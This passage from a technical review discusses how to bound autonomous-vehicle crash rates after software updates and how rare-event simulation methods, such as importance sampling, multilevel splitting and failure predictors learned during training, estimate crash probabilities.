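A prior is conservative only with respect to a particular question. The worst-case prior for a confidence level can be too optimistic for predicting the average crash rate, and vice versa. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with the data. They considered a safety monitor that can raise false alarms or miss dangers, and a log that records its failures but not their type. Even a deliberately cautious use of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

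### What an update does to the old miles

All these calculations assume the car doesn't change. Retraining produces a new policy, because it can change every weight in the network. A developer who retrains the policy to handle construction zones better may also change how it turns left. The new policy's crash rate may be higher or lower than the old one's. Even within a single training run, a later checkpoint can be worse than an earlier one.

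Suppose an old release has driven 50 million miles and its replacement has driven 2 million, and neither has had a crash that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers on surface streets have 0.11 such crashes per million miles. What is the 95% upper limit on the new release's rate?

An assessor who treats the old record as irrelevant counts only the 2 million new miles. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3.0/2 = 1.5 per million miles, 14 times the human rate. This is also the official approach of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability.

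If we instead assume that the update left the crash rate unchanged, we can pool the miles from before and after it. This gives a rate of 3.0/52 = 0.058 per million miles, about half the human rate.

Between the two, an assessor can discount the old miles by counting each as a fraction w of a new one. The limit is then 3.0/(50w + 2), which is 0.11 when w = 0.5, equal to the human rate. But the assessor can't determine w from the crash record.

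*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in one city in winter and will now drive there in summer, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones, which suggests a w of about 0.12. With that value, the limit in the 50-million-mile example would be 0.37, more than three times the human rate.

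But the software stayed the same in the example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. The paper also found that beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost no benefit. With a fixed discount, the extra miles would keep counting.

### Assuming the new release is probably no worse

In later work, the City group replaced the discount with a belief that is easier to argue about, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the general case of a replacement that engineers think is better.

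In an example for cars by Zhao and colleagues, the old release has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance that gave 95% confidence in the earlier calculation. If the assessor is certain that the new release is no worse than the old one, the new release needs no further miles to reach the same confidence. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs 19 million miles without a death, and if the assessor is 80% certain, it needs 170 million.

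The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old release needed with no earlier driving evidence, because the assessor started with more confidence in the old release. The assessor was 90% sure that the old release met the engineering goal, but the only stated belief about the new release is an 80% chance that it is no worse than the old one.

Beyond a certain distance, more crash-free miles on the old release reduce confidence in the new one. In the examples that Salako and colleagues give, the old record helps most at around 500 million miles. These examples assume a 95% chance overall (φ) that the new release is no worse than the old. An exceptionally safe old release is hard to match, so learning that the old one was exceptional makes it more likely that the new one is worse.

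Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this by making the stronger assumption that the new version is no worse than the old with probability φ, whatever the old version's crash rate was. More miles driven by the old version then never lower confidence in the new one, but on their own they can't raise it above φ.

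This assumption gives a simple estimate for the worked example. With a flat prior, 50 million crash-free miles give a probability of 1 − e^(−50r) that the old rate is below r per million miles. The probability that the new rate is also below r is therefore at least

φ × (1 − e^(−50r))

With φ = 99%, this reaches 95% at r = 0.064, almost as good as pooling. With φ = 90%, it can't reach 95% on its own, so the 2 million new miles have to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. They can do that only for a limit of about 0.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. A modest change in φ, which is a judgement, therefore makes the limit about six times as high.

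The stronger assumption is more plausible for some updates than others. If a developer adds an independent monitor that can only brake when the car would otherwise crash, almost every crash the new system has would also have happened with the old one. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a change meant to improve performance need not improve safety. For example, a policy retrained to hesitate less at junctions might perform better without being safer.

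A developer would naturally estimate φ from its history of updates. By the same track-record rule as before, a φ of 99% would require 98 earlier updates, none of which made the car less safe. To know that, the developer would have had to measure the crash rate after each update, which the assumption was supposed to make unnecessary, so for serious crashes there is little evidence for a φ of 99% for a retrained network.

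### Fitting a trend

A reliability-growth model treats each update as one step in a steady trend. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies one of the best known, the Crow-AMSAA model, to self-driving cars. Engineers first developed it for military equipment. The expected number of crashes in the first t miles is a power law:

N(t) = (t/η)^β

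Here η sets the scale and β determines the trend. The current crash rate is the slope of this curve:

rate = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1) = β × N(t)/t

The current rate is thus β times the average rate since testing began. It falls over time if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, the current rate is half the lifetime average, and total mileage must quadruple for the current rate to halve.

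Without any crashes, the model can't estimate β. An assessor who borrowed β = 0.5 from the trend in minor crashes would get a limit of 0.5 × 0.058 = 0.029 serious crashes per million miles for the new release. This is lower than the limit from pooling because the assessor has assumed that the update continued the improvement.

| Approach | Assumption about the update | Upper limit per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
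|---|---|---|---|
| Start from zero | The old record is irrelevant | 1.5 | 14 times |
| Probably no worse, φ = 90% | One chance in ten that it did harm | about 0.4 | 3.5 times |
| Discount, w = 0.12 | An old mile is worth an eighth of a new one | 0.37 | 3.4 times |
| Discount, w = 0.5 | An old mile is worth half a new one | 0.11 | equal |
| Probably no worse, φ = 99% | One chance in a hundred that it did harm | 0.06 | 0.6 times |
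| Pool | It left the crash rate unchanged | 0.058 | 0.5 times |
| Growth model, β = 0.5 | It continued a steady improvement | 0.029 | 0.3 times |

The highest limit is 50 times the lowest, and every one comes from the same 52 million crash-free miles.

Waymo has had enough injury crashes to fit the model. Outside Atlanta, its cars had 94 in the first 127.2 million miles and 176 in the first 262.7 million. These totals give β = 0.86, with a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 1.07. The interval includes 1, so the fit, like the quarterly rates, is compatible with no change in the crash rate.

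Most published fits use disengagements, which are far more common than crashes. A disengagement occurs when a test car hands control back to its safety driver or the driver takes over. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted several related curves to data from California test cars. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) summarises that work as finding that reliability was improving for both Waymo and Cruise.

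*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) supports only half of that conclusion. It refits 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019 with a simpler model, in which the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. The rate fell by 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI, and was flat for Zoox. Waymo's estimated rate fell by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson model allows, and correcting for this gives an interval from a 5% fall to a 1% rise. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) likewise describes growth-model results for Waymo's disengagements as sensitive to the choice of model.

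A clear downward trend in disengagements would still be weak evidence about crashes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the count depends on the safety driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger. As the software improves, drivers may come to trust it and take over too late, so disengagements can fall without any reduction in danger.

Their second objection, which applies to any trend, is that even if most updates help, some may do harm, and the prediction that matters is the one for the latest release. A fitted curve can't reflect a bad update until failures occur. They recommend using growth models to plan tests, and perhaps as one source for a prior, but not to decide whether a car is safe enough.

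### Why Waymo pools its releases

Waymo's published safety comparison pools every software release since its driverless service began. Waymo gives three reasons:

- Dividing the miles among releases would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison.
- The fleet has grown so fast that recent miles dominate the total anyway.
- Research on older safety technology does the same. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for instance, often combine systems from several manufacturers.

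The second reason is largely true, since more than half of the 271.3 million miles were driven after September 2025. Pooling is also the right choice for Waymo's stated question of how its service as a whole has affected the number of crashes.

Waymo says it assesses separately, before release, whether each new version is safe. It tests each candidate against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. It then makes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for why it considers the system safe enough to drive without a human. The road record later provides a check on whether this process works. This approach is sensible, but the public data don't include test results for each release, so an outsider can't use those results to set a prior or a value of φ.

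The pooled record can hide an update that makes the driving worse. Suppose Waymo's next release had twice the injury-crash rate of its predecessors. Over its first 10 million miles, it would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. The pooled reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82.1% to 81.5%, a change too small to notice. Even a release as dangerous as the average human driver would lower the pooled reduction only to 79%.

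If the new release were looked at separately, its 13 crashes would stand out, because the old rate would produce that many only about 2% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends this kind of check, in which engineers treat each update as a repair and compare failure rates before and after it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further and says that test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same software version, so every version needs some road testing of its own.

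A staged release limits the harm while that evidence comes in. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose starting a new system on a small scale and using its safe operation to justify each expansion. However, a smaller fleet takes longer to accumulate miles. Waymo's whole fleet drives 10 million miles in about 18 days, but a tenth of it would need six months, and the next software update might well be released before then.

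Even the whole fleet drives too few miles to show quickly whether an update has made serious crashes more frequent. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, there would still be an 80% chance of seeing none in the first 10 million miles. A developer who wants to catch such a regression early has to look for it before release, mostly in simulation.

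## Can simulation measure a rare crash rate with fewer runs?

Simulation can measure a rare crash rate with fewer runs, and in some published tests it needed thousands of times fewer. Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Multilevel splitting starts new simulations from the earlier ones that came closest to a crash. Both methods save runs by concentrating on situations where crashes seem likely. If the policy also crashes in other situations, the estimate is usually too low, and the standard error doesn't reveal the problem.

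### What naive sampling costs

In naive sampling, the tester draws episodes as often as they occur in normal driving and counts the crashes. If the crash probability is p and the tester makes N independent runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

Estimating a crash probability of one in a million with a 10% error takes 1/(0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in a crash. Much smaller tests are close to useless. With 100,000 runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no crashes, which gives an estimate of zero. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, points out that such an estimate misses even the order of magnitude.

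Whether 100 million runs are practical depends on the simulator. At nine seconds each, they add up to 28.5 years of driving, which Gigaflow could simulate in about three hours at the speed of its final test. Commercial software runs far more slowly. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of a driverless truck's software, or 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the cloud price they quote. The developer would have to pay that again after every software update.

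### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the normal distribution of traffic scenes with a more dangerous one, and gives each crash a weight that undoes the change. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in normal driving and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the policy crashes in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. After N runs,

estimated crash probability = (1/N) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

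A scene x that ends in a crash comes up with probability q(x) and adds p(x)/q(x) to the sum when it does. On average it adds q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) per run, the same as in naive sampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests equals the true crash probability. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every crash scene that can occur in normal driving.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one trip in 1,000, and the policy crashes in one in 1,000 of those trips, so the crash probability is one in a million per trip. If the tester puts the child in half of the simulated runs, each of these crashes gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Estimating the probability with a 10% error takes about 100 crashes, which requires 100,000 runs with the child and 200,000 runs in total. That is 500 times fewer than the 100 million runs needed if the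 child appears at the normal rate. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million.

Putting the child in every run would again halve the number of runs needed. But q(x) would then be zero for all trips without the child, so the test could never find a crash of a different kind.

The best sampler would draw only scenes that end in a crash, in proportion to how often they occur. Every run would then have a weight equal to the crash probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the crash probability, but it is a useful target.

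### Learning where to look

A realistic traffic scene has hundreds of variables, too many for a tester to choose the dangerous combinations by hand. The cross-entropy method learns them from simulations:

1. Run a batch of scenes from the current sampler, which starts as normal traffic.
2. Pick out the most dangerous 1% or so.
3. Adjust the sampler's parameters to make scenes like these more likely, using the weights p(x)/q(x) so that common dangers count for more than freakish ones.
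4. Repeat until dangerous scenes are frequent, then fix the sampler and run the final weighted test.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a learned driving policy on a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 highway in California. Networks trained on recorded traffic controlled five other cars. The sampler could change the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 numbers that determined how they drove. It learned to box in the policy's car and to make the cars behind that car about 20% faster.

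Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their current speeds. The researchers measured how often it fell below a very short threshold. Their sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many of these events as naive sampling.

The first of the two policies they tested relied mainly on laser readings. For its rarest event, the gain in precision was smaller. They estimated a probability of 20 per million from 100,000 weighted runs, with a standard error of 9. The same number of naive runs gave 20 with a standard error of 14. But the sampler first had to learn from 500,000 runs, in 100 batches of 5,000. Naive sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5.8 per million, roughly two-thirds that of the weighted test.

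Learning a sampler is therefore worthwhile only if crashes are rare enough or the learning takes little computation. For a second policy, which drove from camera images and took 15 times as long to simulate, O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20 batches of 1,000 runs. The sampler still found dangerous events up to 18 times as often as naive sampling did.

### When the sampler misses a kind of crash

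Suppose the policy in the earlier example has another weakness. One trip in 1,000 has a mattress in the road, never on the same trip as the child, and the policy crashes in one of every 1,000 of those trips as well. The true crash probability is now two in a million. The tester hasn't thought of mattresses, so they appear only in the half of the runs without the child, at about their natural rate. About 100 of the 200,000 runs have a mattress, and those runs produce an average of 0.1 crashes in total.

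In 90% of such tests, no mattress crash happens, and the tester reports a rate of one in a million, half the true figure, with an apparent error of 10%. In most of the remaining tests, there is one mattress crash, with a weight of about 2, and the estimate is 11 in a million. The average over all tests is two in a million, so the method is unbiased, but almost every individual test is badly wrong, usually too low.

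A careful tester would look at the runs without the child separately. None of those 100,000 runs ended in a crash, so by the rule of three, the crash probability on such trips could be as high as 30 in a million. The 10% error applies only to the risk from the child, and for all other risks the test is a naive one with only 100,000 runs.

A sampler that has moved further from normal traffic can be even worse. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove this for a bell curve with dangerous values at both ends. If the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any value above 4 or below −4 counts as a crash, the true crash probability is 63 per million. A sampler centred on 4 finds crashes in half its runs, but it would almost never find one below −4, which is eight standard deviations from its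 centre. After 10,000 runs, the estimate would be about 32 per million, with an apparent error of 2%.

If the lower danger zone began at −3, the true probability would be over 40 times the estimate. The apparent error would still be 2%, because the tester calculates it from the crashes the sampler found.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) recommends Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities, which hold for weighted estimates from a finite number of runs, whatever the shape of the distribution. But the bounds they give can be very loose. In the example with the child, no weight exceeds 2, and Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees at 95% confidence only that the estimate is no more than 0.0055 too low, a margin 5,000 times the estimate. Bennett's inequality is tighter if the tester knows the variance, but if the runs miss a kind of crash, the measured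 variance will also be too small.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the crash in stages, so it doesn't need a sampler designed in advance. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use a version that chooses the stages as it goes along. With a tenth of the episodes surviving each stage, it works like this:

1. Run a batch of episodes from normal traffic and record the shortest time to collision in each.
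2. Set a level that the most dangerous 10% of episodes pass, and discard the rest.
3. Refill the batch with copies of the survivors. Make small random changes to each copy's starting scene, rerun it, and reject any change that takes it back above the level. The rule for accepting changes also favours scenes that are common in normal traffic, so that the batch stays representative of the traffic that passes the level.
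4. Set a stricter level that 10% of the new batch pass, and continue until passing the level means crashing.
5. Multiply the fractions that passed.

If a tenth of the batch passes each of six levels, the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With n independent episodes per level, the squared relative error of each fraction is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × n) = 9/n. When the errors are small, these squared errors add, so the crash probability has a squared relative error of 54/n. A relative error of 10% means 54/n = 0.1², which gives n = 5,400, or 32,400 episodes in total.

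The rarer the crash, the more runs this method saves. For a crash that is ten times as rare, naive simulation needs ten times as many runs, but this method needs only one more level.

| Crash probability | Naive runs for 10% error | Ideal splitting runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 8,100 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 32,400 | 3,100 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 72,900 | 1.4 million |

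Real tests need many more simulations than these figures because the copies aren't independent. A copy with one small change is almost the same episode as its parent, so 5,400 episodes descended from 540 survivors contain less information than 5,400 independent ones. Making more changes to each copy reduces the resemblance, but every change takes another simulation. With ten changes per copy, the one-in-a-million test needs about 248,000 simulations. If the remaining resemblance doubles the variance at each level, it needs about 500,000, which is 200 times fewer than naive sampling but 15 times the ideal figure.

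Splitting also needs a continuous measure of how close each episode came to a crash. If the simulator reports only "crash" or "no crash", there are no intermediate levels to set. And the measure has to fall gradually before the crashes that matter. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, the time to collision may look safe until the last second. The first level would then discard most episodes that were one small change away from such a crash, and the final estimate would leave out much of this risk.

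Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI, on a simulated highway with five other cars. They counted a run as a failure when the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. This happened in about one in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once per 1,250 miles. The rate doesn't apply to the product on the road, because the simulation had no radar and no human driver to take over.

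For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with the same number of naive runs. The researchers then trained a sampler on the failures found by splitting and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even after they gave naive sampling extra runs to account for the splitting stage. For events more common than about one in 1,000, naive sampling was better than splitting.

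### Settling for an upper limit

Arief and colleagues compared these methods on an artificial problem with two separate danger zones and a known answer. The cross-entropy method, using a single bell curve as its sampler, found only one of the zones. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their apparent error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. A sampler made of two bell curves did well, but for a real driving policy nobody knows in advance how many curves are needed.

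They address this by calculating an upper limit on the crash probability instead of the probability itself. The method assumes that if the policy crashes in one scene, it also crashes in any scene that is more extreme in every respect, a property called orthogonal monotonicity. Under this assumption, a run without a crash means that all milder scenes are safe too.

The method first makes exploratory runs and trains a neural network to separate safe scenes from dangerous ones. It then moves the network's boundary until every scene not proved safe counts as dangerous. Finally, it finds the most likely scenes in each part of this enlarged danger zone and directs part of the sampling to each. The result may be too high, but if the assumption holds, a missed danger zone can't make it too low. In one test on a random walk, the upper limits were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

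Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another car that changed its throttle at random every four seconds for a minute. They needed 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. They estimated that naive sampling would take 3.7 months.

But the following car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed formula under which harder braking by the car ahead is reliably more dangerous. A learned policy might respond well to a sudden stop but too late to a gentle one, perhaps because its training data contained few gentle stops. The assumption would then be false, and Arief and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't hold for such a system.

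### Dense reinforcement learning

Long drives cause a further problem for importance sampling. If the test changes how other vehicles behave during an episode, the episode's weight is a product over all the time steps:

weight = product over k of [normal probability of action k / test probability of action k]

Suppose each altered action multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight stays at 1. After three altered actions, the average squared weight is 1.25³, or about 2, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed. After 100, it is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion. A handful of runs then have almost all the weight, and the rest add little to the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* gives this variance as one reason many testing methods handle only short scenes with a few vehicles.

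Feng, Yan and colleagues proposed changing the traffic only at a few critical moments (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021). For the rest of the drive, every vehicle behaves normally and the weight doesn't change. Feng, Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to choose the moment, the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023).

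Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost nothing in normal traffic is relevant to a crash. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. In a related experiment, where the network was trained only to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on the full data made no progress.

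In the basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres per episode on a two-lane highway. Estimating its crash probability to within 30% took an average of 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million for naive sampling, or about 2,100 times as many. Feng and colleagues claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments. These figures exclude the training of the surrounding traffic, but the same trained traffic was reused to test a second driving model and sped up that test about a thousandfold.

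The dangerous traffic raised the crash rate per episode 20,000-fold, from 0.158 to 3,210 per million. The speed-up was only about 2,000-fold because the crashes had very unequal weights. The 190 million naive runs would give the same precision with about 30 crashes as the 91,000 runs in dangerous traffic would with about 290.

Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million naive episodes, which is unusually thorough. Their figures imply about 37 crashes in those episodes, so the benchmark has a standard error of 16%. If the result had missed a kind of crash that made up half the risk, the check would detect the error, but perhaps not if that kind made up only a tenth.

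The paper also gives an example of a misleading sampler. In one variant, the network learned from traffic that the network itself controlled. The final estimate was too low, even though the crash rate had risen steadily during training, which looked like progress.

### What recent tests achieve

The same research group, at the University of Michigan, has since moved from highways to city streets. *TeraSim* (2025) describes their simulator, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current method. At each time step, the program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the highest total, while all other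 vehicles drive normally.

The program can't look inside the software it is testing, so it estimates the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver. A learned policy may fail where a human wouldn't, for instance by braking for no reason. The human model doesn't lead the sampler to make such situations more common, so the test may miss them, as the earlier tester missed the mattress.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, reports a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. The system drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track with traffic lights and roundabouts, and it received the exact positions of other vehicles instead of having to detect them. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the researchers' figure for human drivers, 3.00 per million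 miles. *TeraSim* had reported 4.16 per 1,000 miles for the same system, from about 6,000 episodes. Both papers report the same computing time, 936 hours, so they may describe overlapping experiments.

This is a complete city-driving test that yields a crash rate, which the 2018 and 2019 studies didn't offer. But a system that crashes every 332 miles hardly needs a rare-event method, because naive sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. Producing the same number with a policy as safe as the average human driver would take 33 million miles, and the researchers have not yet shown that their city test works at that level of safety.

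Computing time could also become a problem, since each lap took an average of 16 minutes. If a much safer system needed 91,000 laps, the number of runs in the highway test, they would take nearly three years on the same computers.

### Finding crashes and measuring their rate

Many tests search for crashes without estimating how often they happen. Adaptive stress testing, the best-known method of this kind, uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent to make the car crash. The opponent gets a higher reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones. If the car doesn't crash, the opponent gets a penalty, which is smaller if the car came closer to a collision.

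Warner and colleagues used it on the truck software. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the opponent added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains the type of network used in image generators on the most dangerous errors found so far, then uses it to generate more. They first gave each search method 1,000 training runs.

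| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

All three rows describe the same truck software. Only the naive row measures the crash rate directly, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% per run. The 94.6% measures how good the opponent became at causing crashes.

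Most of those crashes were also extremely improbable. The average log-probability of the errors was about 1,380 lower for stress testing than for the diffusion method, which corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹. Stress testing also tended to find the same failure pattern repeatedly, while the diffusion method found more varied crashes. However, the truck's brakes could not have prevented four of the diffusion method's nine crashes.

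To estimate a crash rate from either search, the tester would need to know how likely the search was to generate each set of errors and how likely those errors are on the road. Warner and colleagues used the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, and deliberately did not measure real sensor errors. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but a crash rate estimated this way would describe a sensor that only just met the specification.

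Besides estimating a crash rate, Liu and colleagues separately put Autoware.Universe through 14 tests of basic skills, of which it passed six. It collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The researchers chose those cases to cover different levels of difficulty, so the 79% is not an estimate of how often the system would hit jaywalkers in real traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises benchmarks that don't distinguish between testing skills and estimating crash rates, such as the CARLA Leaderboard, which adds up failures from ordinary and critical test cases without explaining how the mix relates to real traffic.

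Learned generators of dangerous scenes raise the same issue. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. It models how a crash develops, from the driver's intention to awareness of risk, emergency response and collision. CrashSim is meant to improve on earlier generators, whose vehicles often move or behave unrealistically.

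More realistic crashes make better tests, but a tester can't learn how rare dangerous scenes are from a generator that produces nothing else. To estimate a crash rate, the tester must calculate each scene's probability under both the generator and normal traffic. Norden and colleagues trained a normalising flow as their sampler, a type of network designed to make the probability under the generator easy to calculate. Calculating the probability under normal traffic requires a good model of that traffic, and any error in the model carries over to the estimated crash rate.

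Searching for crashes is still useful preparation for measuring their rate. A tester can run several different searches, build a sampler that covers every kind of crash they find, and keep a share of the runs for normal traffic. This makes it less likely that the sampler misses a kind of crash, but can't rule that out. The searches also take runs, though a developer who has saved earlier checkpoints of the policy may be able to need fewer by training a failure predictor on those checkpoints' crashes.

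## Can the crashes of half-trained policies reveal the risk of the finished one?

Crashes during training partly reveal the finished policy's risk. A policy tends to crash in the same kinds of situation late in training as it did earlier, so testers can use a log of its early crashes to choose where to test the finished version. In one racing simulator, estimating a crash rate this way took 750 runs instead of 11,000. The log is much less useful for judging how low the rate has fallen, and it can miss dangers that appear only late in training.

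The idea comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. The researchers wanted to use importance sampling, but a tester can't learn which situations are dangerous from a policy that hardly ever fails. One of their policies, which kept a simulated humanoid robot standing, fell once in 110,000 runs. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs, so a test as long as its whole training would have produced only two or three falls. Earlier versions of the policy fell far more often, and the researchers already had those falls in the training log.

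### How the method works

1. During training, record each episode's starting situation, the training iteration and whether the policy crashed. If the training program adds random noise to the policy's actions, record the amount of noise too.
2. Discard the start of training, when the policy crashes almost everywhere. Train a failure predictor on the rest. This is a second, small network that estimates the chance of a crash from the starting situation, the iteration and the noise.
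3. Draw a situation x from normal driving and ask the predictor for f(x), the chance that the finished policy crashes in it. Keep the situation with probability f(x)^α, where α is usually ½, and otherwise draw another.
4. Run the finished policy in the situations kept, and give each crash a weight that undoes the selection.

After N runs, the estimate is

crash probability = Z × (1/N) × Σ cᵢ / f(xᵢ)^α

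cᵢ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of f(x)^α over normal driving. The predictor is much faster than the simulator, so rejecting most situations is practical. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it as long as f(x) is never zero where a crash is possible.

A tester who only wants to find a crash can run just the situations predicted to be riskiest. In the driving experiments, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random situations, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy crashed.

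### Why the best power is one half

Testing situations in direct proportion to their predicted danger is a mistake when the same starting situation can, by chance, end in a crash on one run and not on another.

With p(x) and q(x) again standing for the probabilities of situation x in normal driving and in the test, the average squared contribution of a run is

Σ q(x) × f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]² = Σ p(x)² × f(x) / q(x)

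The estimate has the same average for every valid q, so the best q is the one that minimizes this sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least [Σ p(x) × √f(x)]². It reaches that minimum when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), which is the rule in step 3 with α = ½.

With any other power, the sum is

[Σ p(x) × f(x)^α] × [Σ p(x) × f(x)^(1−α)]

Swapping α and 1 − α leaves this unchanged. So if every situation carries some risk, a power of 1 is exactly as inefficient as a power of 0, which is naive sampling.

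Suppose 1% of tracks have a sharp bend, and the policy crashes once in 100 runs on those tracks. On the other 99%, it crashes once in a million runs.

| Power α | Share of runs with a sharp bend | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive sampling) | 1% | 990,000 |
| ½ | 50% | 39,000 |
| 1 | 99% | 990,000 |

With a power of 1, only 1% of runs are on ordinary tracks. A crash there is very unlikely, but it has 10,000 times the weight of a crash on a sharp bend, so a single one ruins the estimate.

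If the starting situation fully determines the outcome, f(x) is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square root. The rule then reduces to the ideal sampler, which draws only scenes that end in a crash.

### Why the level of the prediction hardly matters

A predictor trained on weaker policies will often overestimate the finished policy's risk. Uesato and colleagues use a simple example to show why this may be harmless. Suppose the crash probability is a product of two factors:

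f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g depends only on the situation and h only on the checkpoint θ. Suppose an early checkpoint crashes on 20% of tracks with a hairpin bend and 5% of tracks without one, and the finished policy crashes 100 times less often on both, at 0.2% and 0.05%. A predictor that doesn't account for this improvement still rates hairpin tracks as four times as dangerous as the others, so it selects the same mix of tracks as a perfect predictor would. Its overestimate also cancels out of the crash-rate estimate, because it raises Z and f(xᵢ)^α by the same factor.

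In this example, the early checkpoint also produces 100 times as many crashes per episode for learning the pattern g. The finished policy's own runs then determine the level.

Real training doesn't follow such a simple formula. A policy may learn to handle hairpins long before double bends, which changes where it crashes as well as how often. The predictor takes the training iteration as an input so that it can learn some of these changes, if the log contains enough crashes from late in training.

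### Results in racing and humanoid control

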